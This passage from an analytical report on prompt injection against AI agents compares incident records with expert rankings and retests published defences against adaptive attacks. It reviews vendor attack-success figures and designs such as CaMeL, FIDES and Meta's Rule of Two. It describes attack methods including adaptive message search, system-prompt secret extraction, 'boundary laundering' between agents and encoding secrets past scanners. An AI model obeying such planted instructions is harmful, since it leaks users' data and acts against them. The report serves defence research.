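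This probably makes the public record overrepresent open-source components relative to commercial assistants. Vendors can fix a leaked password or a faulty permission just as privately, so this bias can explain prompt injection's low rank only if the attack is more concentrated in online services than other risks are. Many of the best-known demonstrations did target online services, such as Copilot, Slack AI and ChatGPT. Vendors could settle the question by publishing how many private reports they receive of each type of flaw and how many of those lead to a CVE.

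New reporting laws may not fill the gap. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act began requiring manufacturers to report certain security problems on 11 September 2026. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) describes that duty as "aimed elsewhere". It applies to severe incidents and to flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so it wouldn't cover a flaw that only researchers had demonstrated. Another EU law, DORA, requires financial companies to send a first notice of a major incident within four hours, according to Help Net Security. A notice written that quickly will rarely identify a prompt injection, such as a sentence in an email, as the cause.

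### Whether the experts overrate the risk

Lambros rightly warns against assuming that the experts are wrong just because counting feels more objective than asking people, but they could still be wrong. Scans of the public web have found few serious attempts at data theft, and EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack have no known victims. Knowing that prompt injection topped the previous lists may also have influenced the survey respondents.

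Many of the people involved work for companies that sell protection. Wilson is a senior executive at the security company Exabeam, and Lambros works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. Security vendors also sponsor the project. Vendors' staff see attacks that never become public, and their judgement may be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell protection.

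Experts may also be considering how much damage a successful attack could do, or expecting more attacks as companies give agents more access. In either case, a low count in past records doesn't refute their ranking. OWASP could reduce this ambiguity by asking practitioners separately how often they expect each risk to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

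| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many serious attempts fail, and poorly defended companies suffer more | Mostly OWASP's own account, while researchers keep finding undefended systems |
| The catalogues fit the attack badly | People who label records by hand, with several labels allowed, find much more prompt injection | It came third in the sample of 100 advisories |
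| Vendors fix flaws without publishing them | Private reports far outnumber CVEs, by a wider margin than for other risks | Several examples but no overall count |
| Experts overrate the risk | It stays rare at companies that log everything and investigate every incident | Few known victims, but also few companies with such logs |

More than one of these explanations may be right. The poor fit with catalogues has the best support, because Shifat and colleagues found the problem in the advisories themselves. It would also be the easiest to test further. OWASP could have people label a random sample of 400 of its 6,639 records, marking every risk that contributed to each one. If prompt injection contributed to 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The result would show how much of the gap comes from how the classifiers sorted the records, but not how many attacks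 the records omit.

Lambros advises companies to spend first where the vote and the records agree, because two independent sources then support the same priority. Excessive agency is the clearest case, according to Zenity's Michael Bargury, whom OWASP quotes in its announcement. The vote isn't fully independent of the records, since practitioners read about public incidents and may vote accordingly. Some incidents recorded under excessive agency may have begun with a prompt injection that nobody identified. Lambros adds that companies should give their own exposure data more weight than any published ranking.

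### Losing the cause between the attack and the database

Harm databases are also limited because someone has to notice an incident and work out its cause before anyone can record it. Lambros points out that a model following a poisoned instruction gives a fluent, confident answer, while most monitoring looks for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output.

Losing cases at each stage of reporting can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in one year companies suffer 200 prompt injections and 100 thefts from badly configured databases. They notice 30% of the injections, trace half of those to the planted text and publish half of the cases they trace, so 15 reach the public record with the right cause. If they notice 80% of the database thefts, trace 90% of those and publish half of the traced cases, 36 reach the record. The record would then show fewer than half as many prompt injections as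 database thefts, even though twice as many occurred.

OWASP set aside 1,075 of its 7,714 records, about 14%, because they had too little detail to classify. If victims of prompt injection are less likely than victims of other incidents to find out what happened, setting those records aside would have lowered its rank too.

### Tracing an attack to its entry point with Origin

Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool to help investigators find where an attack entered an agent. Their main example concerns GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that investigates a question and writes a report. A user complains that one report contains false information. The model might have made it up, or someone might have tampered with a web page or planted a false document in the user's own collection.

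The program's log lists the question, the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model. According to Cai and colleagues, that was enough to rule out that the model had made something up or that someone had tampered with a web page. The log didn't show which call in the program's code had loaded the planted document. The investigator needs to know which call it was to find the document, which may be one of hundreds, and to tell the developers what to log in future.

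An automated analysis of the source code found 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted text. Comparing the code with the log eliminated only 377. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would take hours, because a call's purpose is often unclear from the surrounding code. A function called "load", for example, might read a web page or a stored document.

Origin tracks where the result of each call goes in the program. It also groups functions by their role in the agent, such as receiving a request, recalling stored material or assembling the model's prompt. Developers first have to label some of the functions that exchange data with outside or internal sources. In the tests, these made up 2.4% to 8.9% of each application's functions. The investigator can then query Origin for the parts of the program through which stored documents could reach the prompt and affect what the agent does.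 The investigator picks a start and an end point from the result and runs a second query for the exact path between them.

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on five open-source applications and eight attacks, which involved indirect injection, poisoned memory or documents, or a combination. The investigator found the right entry point every time, with two queries in five cases and four in the other three. The first query in each search narrowed the data flow under consideration to between 6.49% and 35.76% of the program's total. Cai and colleagues gave three existing code analysis tools the correct entry point and asked them only to confirm the path, but two failed on all eight attacks and the third succeeded on one.

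Cai and colleagues call the eight cases security incidents, but they name no victims and knew the right answers in advance, so the attacks were probably staged. They also don't say who the investigator was. They recruited four outside participants, but only to test how quickly and accurately people could label functions with help from a language model, so it is unclear how well someone unfamiliar with Origin would do after a real attack.

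The tool also needs the application's source code, which a customer of a commercial assistant won't have. Even if the tool finds the entry point, the investigator can't recover the attacker's text if the program didn't log what went into the call, and can only tell the developers where to add logging.

Origin's largest limitation is that it was designed for applications in which the developer's code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues say most existing applications work this way. They exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model decides at each step what to do next, because the source code alone can't show which tool brought in the malicious text. Origin's tracing also fails when a software framework chooses which function to run. It did trace one attack on SWE-agent, a coding agent whose model chooses its own tools, but only because the entry point and the harmful effect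 were both outside the part of the program where the model makes those choices.

Claude chose which commands to run when it sorted Cline's bug reports, and in Khan's tests the damage began when it chose to install a package. Origin probably couldn't have traced that step from the code. An investigator would have needed a log of what Claude read and which commands it ran on 28 January, but the public accounts of the theft don't include one.

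## Testing published defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried to prevent prompt injection by marking untrusted text, training models to rank or separate their instructions, and screening text before the model reads it. Researchers who proposed such defences usually reported that few attacks got through. When other researchers wrote new attacks for each defence, most of the defences let through far more attacks.

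### Marking, training and screening

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, changes how untrusted text looks to the model. The application can put markers around an email, insert a symbol between its words, or convert it to an encoding that the model can still read. The developer instructs the model to treat text in this form as material to work on and not to follow any orders in it. The prompts that raised GPT-4's separation score to 95.3% used the same idea. A related defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither defence requires training, so a developer can add them to any model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attacks against both defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and found success rates as low as 1%.

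Instruction hierarchy training, which OpenAI uses, teaches a model to follow the higher-ranked source when messages conflict. The review *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) concludes that this training reduces attacks without eliminating them. It cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections.

StruQ puts instructions and data in separate sections of the input, divided by reserved markers. Its developers trained models on examples in which the data contains a command and the correct answer ignores it. This resembles the separate inputs that Willison hoped for in 2022, except that the separation depends on what the model has learned. SecAlign trains a model to prefer an answer that follows the user over an answer to the same input that follows the injection. Maloyan and Namiot give original attack success rates of under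 2% for StruQ and 2% for SecAlign, down from 96% without SecAlign.

A detector is a separate program that reads the text and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Most detectors are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Microsoft used a classifier of this general kind in Copilot. Others use a hidden test. Data Sentinel instructs a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text.

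### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, retested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to succeed. In most of the attacks, software proposed messages, scored the results, then kept and revised the most promising messages. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand, because software can sometimes score well without achieving the attacker's goal.

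| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Marking | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Under 2% | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |

Detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attack software was given no information about it, and 95% when the software was given details of how it worked. For Data Sentinel, the team instead measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task. Accuracy was over 80%, about the same as with no defence.

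Fixed and adaptive attacks can differ in the number of attempts as well as the wording of the messages. A fixed test sends a message from a list and records what happens. An adaptive search can discard many failures before it finds a message that works, so a 96% success rate doesn't mean that 96 of every 100 messages succeeded. Nasr and colleagues didn't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of trying more often. They also used different tests for different defences and warn against ranking the defences by these results.

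The study also included a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack agents in 40 AgentDojo challenges and together beat all of them. On a subset of challenges that the team also attacked by other means, the fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants succeeded 100% of the time. A challenge counted as beaten if any participant succeeded, and a typical participant would have done worse. The contest produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON, but without the number of attempts these counts don't show which defence was strongest.

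The 12 defences didn't include instruction hierarchy training on its own. The results for StruQ and Meta SecAlign give reason to doubt any model trained only on known attacks, but they don't provide a success rate for the much larger training programmes that AI companies run.

### Why known attacks overstate protection

A test with a fixed list measures how well the messages on the list work on average. An attacker needs only one message that works, and it doesn't have to be on the list. Let F be the list, A all the messages an attacker could send (including those in F), and s(a) the chance that message a succeeds. Then

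average of s(a) over F ≤ maximum of s(a) over A

The attack success rate against a defence can be zero on a fixed list of test messages and close to 1 when the attacker adapts. A larger list helps only if it includes the kinds of message that a determined attacker would find.

Published lists of attacks are especially weak tests because developers may have trained their models on them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

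Years before similar work on prompt injection, image-recognition researchers published many defences against pictures altered to fool a classifier, and others regularly broke them with variants of known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect it against new ones. It worked better to keep generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned, though this mainly protected it against attacks of the same kind.

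A fixed test can mislead developers choosing between defences. Nguyen and colleagues tried several defences on cases from a recent benchmark, INFUSE, in which attacks had often succeeded. Stronger instructions in the prompt cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models also completed fewer of their users' tasks. With safety classifiers designed for chat, the rate was still about 44%. INFUSE's attacks came from templates and didn't change in response to the defence, so the 14.3% is a useful estimate for attackers who don't adapt. Instructions may not be the best protection against attackers who do, since adaptive attacks had beaten both of the marking defences, which also rely on instructions, more than 95% of the time.

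### How much effort and access an attacker needs

One objection to these results is that few real attackers have such resources. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. One of their methods used 32 sessions of five tries for each case. The attackers in these tests also had information that someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually lacks. The researchers' software could read the detectors' confidence scores, and contest participants could see the user's request and the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

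Evidence from outside the laboratory partly supports the objection. Scans of the public web have found prompt injections that are mostly copied phrases and jokes, and published attacks mostly failed when Liu and colleagues tried them on ten commercial applications. A detector trained on known attacks may stop many attempts of this kind. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, though they say detectors can't catch subtler messages without blocking more harmless text.

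In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them by direct injection. The second model sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. They stopped the attack when a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which would normally mean that it contained all three secrets.

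| Defence | Rounds until it broke | Approximate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 | 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
| A statement that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

None of these five defences had fully broken after 250 messages, so a test that stopped there would have made them all look much safer. Their order is less certain, because the team seems to have run only one long campaign against each. The defence that ranked the system prompt above the user did so only with a sentence in the prompt, so its result doesn't apply to models trained on a hierarchy.

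Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all five, none of 5,000 messages extracted a secret. The worst reply scored 0.1, while leaking a single secret would have scored 0.3. The combination might have failed eventually, but it was much stronger than any of its parts. They recommend instead using ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the system prompt. This filter had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but their scoring counted a leak only if the text appeared word for word, which is what the filter blocks. A disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted. In the "Comment and Control" attacks, a simple encoding got secrets past GitHub's scanner in this way. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

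A vendor would probably notice 2,770 strange messages from one customer, but an attacker can often practise in private and send the victim only the final message. Anyone who can buy an assistant can send malicious emails to their own account and watch what happens. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked with automated search are openly available, so an attacker can run them privately and read the scores. Khan tested the Cline attack on a copy of the repository.

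Adapting an attack can also take little money or effort. The contest's prizes averaged $500 per challenge, excluding the participants' unpaid time. Software did most of the rewriting in the automated attacks, and achieving the 76% success rate against MELON required no knowledge of the defence. EchoLeak's developers got past Microsoft's classifier with ordinary office English.

The objection is therefore strongest for custom systems that an attacker can't buy or copy, and for attackers looking for easy victims. It is much weaker for a popular assistant with access to valuable data, because a successful message can justify weeks of work.

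### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

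| Model and setting | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
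| GPT-6 Astra, outside test | 15 attempts, with safeguards | 8.5% |

Safeguards cut the attack success rate for the graphical interface by about a quarter after 200 attempts. Without safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, far lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. As in CAISI's repeated tests, this is probably because some scenarios resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. The average therefore understates the risk to a customer whose product resembles one of the weak scenarios.

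OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23% for what appears to be its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

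The outside test in the same card shows a smaller improvement, about threefold. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests and security tests, used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests in coding, computer use and other tool use. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's internal failure rates would give about a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts for the older model and 3% for Astra. Gray Swan's estimate was lower than 44% for the older model and higher than 3% for Astra. Some mismatch is expected because the two tests used different attacks and attempts within a scenario aren't independent. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train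 its models and to run the internal test. A model could learn to resist GPT-Red's typical attacks better than attacks written by people, much as the image classifiers did.

Generating new attacks during training is still better than training on a fixed list, and the Gray Swan result is evidence that the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's own attacker. But Gray Swan's attacks were also a fixed collection. OpenAI doesn't report results against skilled people given weeks to develop new injections for Astra itself, so the 8.5% may be too low for such attackers.

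Another test in the card shows how much results depend on the scenario. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, followed those instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI classes this as a test of unwanted communication between agents, though it closely resembles indirect injection. Because OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke failures, the 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. But it is much higher than Sol's rates in the card's prompt injection section, which were 3.77% per attempt and 27.0% over 15 attempts.

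TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The figures on indirect injection are therefore the relevant ones for a company that wants an assistant to read email.

### Why the figures are seldom comparable

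Even figures from one company can be hard to compare. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, gives a coding attack success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 4.6, an older model, was 0% in February. These percentages alone don't show whether the newer models were easier to fool or Anthropic was using stronger attacks by June.

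How good a result looks also depends on which model it is compared with. The new model's 0.41% is about a fifth of the rate for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the new model in its summary as broadly comparable to its predecessors. It places the model's scores on coding and computer-use safety tests between those of Opus 4.8 and another earlier model, Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview probably did better than the new model on some of these tests.

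Digital Applied's headline figure of 0.41% could be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios, and this difference matters even more. Anthropic's testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, and attempts were independent with equal chances, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of at least one success in 200. If at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios, the model was far more secure.

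Companies also change their tests as models improve. Anthropic used a new benchmark for part of its finding that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. A test that every model passes is worth replacing, but each replacement makes it harder to follow progress over several years. A company can reduce the problem by running the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

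Safeguards complicate comparisons further because they can change which model handles a request. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about Anthropic's Fable 5.1, paddo (2026) explains that its safeguards pass some requests to a fallback model. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on that fallback model. The tests may have covered more than prompt injection, but a success rate for "Fable 5.1" can evidently combine the behaviour of two models. A developer who uses the same model under different safeguards can't assume the same rate.

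Results from different companies are hard to compare because the attacks, tasks, number of attempts and safeguards can all differ. OpenAI's 0.21% covers its own set of indirect attacks, while Anthropic's 0.41% covers only coding. Using the same outside tester helps only if the tests match. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI reported its Gray Swan result three months later, for attacks drawn from two contests. To rank the two models, Gray Swan would have to run the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts and the safeguards that customers get.

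The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 by 11 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A company that chose Fable 5 for its June results could have been running a different model, with different safeguards, within three months.

Outside researchers have tested Google's models too, but their results are hard to compare with those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards. Deep and colleagues extracted all three secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, with no added defence and the models' normal safety settings. Extracting them from Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds. However, each model served as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was worse at attacking or more likely to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues used the same benchmark for models from all three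 companies, but their four Gemini models were all from the cheaper Flash line. The only Google defence in the October 2025 study was Model Armor, which failed more than 90% of the time when protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result can't be converted into a rate for Google's current assistants, because it covers a detector and a model from 2025 and the assistants have other protections around the model.

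## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even the best results in the 2026 system cards include some attacks that work, and an attacker can keep trying. Some researchers therefore assume that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. The approval check in NetInjectBench did this for one kind of action. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, applies the approach to a whole assistant.

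### CaMeL on one task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget report to a client whose address is in yesterday's meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes, and one of them has added an instruction to also send the payroll file to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the notes before it decides what to do next, so the instruction can change its decision.

CaMeL divides the work between two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design, which would handle this request as follows:

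1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program to open the notes, get the client's address from them, find the report and email it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and records where their text came from.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. The planted line may well fool it, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that involves the payroll file.
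4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes. Before sending the email, it checks a policy, such as a rule that the report may go only to people entitled to read it.

Separating the two models prevents the attacker from adding an action. It doesn't help if the attacker replaces the client's address with their own, because the program would then send the right report to the wrong person. Only the policy check can stop that, and a good policy is hard to write. A policy that allows any address in the notes would allow the attacker's, and one that allows only colleagues' addresses would block the client's. Requiring the address to be in the user's contacts would block a new client.

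### CaMeL's results and costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching in the original tests on AgentDojo, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Their own tests, from October 2026, used newer models and a version of AgentDojo in which one agent takes the user's request and passes parts of it to two to four specialised agents. Shumailov worked on both studies.

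Each model faced 949 attacks, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL running separately inside every agent.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, because any choice would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. The figures therefore measure only how well CaMeL prevents new actions. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn against treating its score as evidence of general robustness.

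All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the way one agent passes work to another. In one, the user asks for feedback to be sent to two people about their websites, and one of the sites contains a planted instruction. The first agent's planning model never sees the site, but its program pastes the feedback into a message to the agent that handles Slack, whose planning model treats the whole message as a request from its user. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They built an attack that uses it, in which a planted database entry made a group of CaMeL agents email job applicants' details to an outsider. Most of AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to exploit this weakness, so the 0.2% probably understates how often an attacker who knew about it could succeed.

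The repair resembles a parameterised database query. An agent sends its instruction in one field and any text from a tool in another, and the interpreter rejects any program that mixes them. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded against any model.

On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test about managing industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that one is necessary, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In several runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby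 dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

CaMeL also needs preparation for each set of tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process results it hasn't seen. *AutoDojo* (2026) omitted CaMeL from its tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark covering GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each. Li and colleagues had earlier reported that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn, but it also completed no tasks.

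The interpreter also has a gap. Suppose a program starts with the value "not urgent" and changes it only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value keeps its trusted label, even though it depends on the email. Garby and colleagues identified this problem, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits it.

### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its model still chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. The software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the model only a name, such as "body of email 1".

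The model can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it, or have a second model that has no tools summarise it. It can also read the text itself, but the software then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers.

FIDES can also limit how much an attacker communicates to the main model. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The second model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the main model has the second model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could still create a false appointment, but could not use a yes-or-no answer to tell the main model to forward the mailbox.

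Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. They had labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack uses. The result is therefore good evidence that the software enforces its labels, but a company wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) later applied the same policy using different software, with one of AgentDojo's own defences also switched on, and the attack success rate stayed below 1%.

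The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But most users have an ordinary agent with no policies, which completed an average of 84% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES. A stronger model narrows this gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with a weaker model.

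Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. The user has delegated a decision to the document in these tasks, as in the request to "do whatever the supplier asks". Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Designs like this should therefore suit an assistant that mostly searches, summarises and forwards better than one that handles invoices.

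Neither design guarantees a true answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The second model follows the instruction, every policy check passes, and the user receives nothing useful. An attacker could also make the model report the wrong bank details for a supplier, and a user who trusted the summary might make the payment themselves. A stricter policy could refuse to pass on anything derived from untrusted text, but the assistant could then no longer send anyone a summary of outside email.

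### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild an agent, but two simpler rules need only a list of what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. Vendors can remove one of the three from their own products, usually external communication, but they can't protect users who combine tools from different sources, such as a mailbox from one company and a web browser from another.

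Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. Meta suggests that a travel assistant, which reads the web and knows the user's details, should ask before it books anything. A research agent could browse and fill in forms freely if its browser isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems could work without approvals if it reads only material from trusted authors.

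Developers can apply either rule in an afternoon, but they have to know everything their agent can reach. Someone applying Meta's rule to Cline's bug-sorting agent might reasonably have overlooked the shared cache that connected it to the publishing tokens. Microsoft missed the route that EchoLeak used to send data out of Copilot. Meta's rule also applies to each session separately, but a note planted in an agent's memory can carry an attacker's text from one session to the next.

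Meta writes that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", which is true if the developer removes one of the three properties altogether. If the agent keeps all three and a person approves its actions, the protection depends on that person. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways such a design can fail.

### What Google and OpenAI shipped

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the protections for Gemini, its assistant in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace products. Besides training the model, Google announced five layers that June:

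- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files.
- Reminders around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Software refuses to display images from outside addresses, and removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers suspicious.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
- Notifications tell users when a defence has blocked something.

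Google wrote that EchoLeak's method of getting data out does not work on Gemini because of the image rule. The rule is deterministic, while the classifiers and reminders depend on a model's judgement. Removing suspicious links falls in between because it is automatic but can miss a newly registered address that doesn't look suspicious yet.

By April 2026 Google had added rules on which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists these rules, link cleaning and user confirmation as deterministic defences. A central policy engine controls them, so staff can block a new attack by changing a setting instead of retraining a model. Such quick fixes are useful, but blocking one known attack gives less assurance than a rule that closes a whole route of attack. Calling confirmation deterministic is generous,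 because the user's answer can vary even if the request always appears. Gavish describes tests that compare attacks on Gmail and Docs with and without each defence but doesn't publish the results.

OpenAI went further with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for customers willing to give up features. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare customers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT makes no live request that an attacker could observe. It also disables or limits images in answers, Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services.

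OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Workplace administrators can also leave chosen apps connected, and any of those apps that can send data outside could leak it.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it blocks routes for sending data out without relying on a model's judgment, but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI partly conceded this in the same February announcement, saying that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some features that use the network. It labeled these features "Elevated Risk", including internet access for its coding agent Codex. The labels don't restrict anything, so users must decide whether to use a labeled feature. Developers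 who turn on internet access for Codex can limit it to a list of approved sites.

### Users who approve almost everything

Coding agents have traditionally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Users therefore do object when the question seems worth considering.

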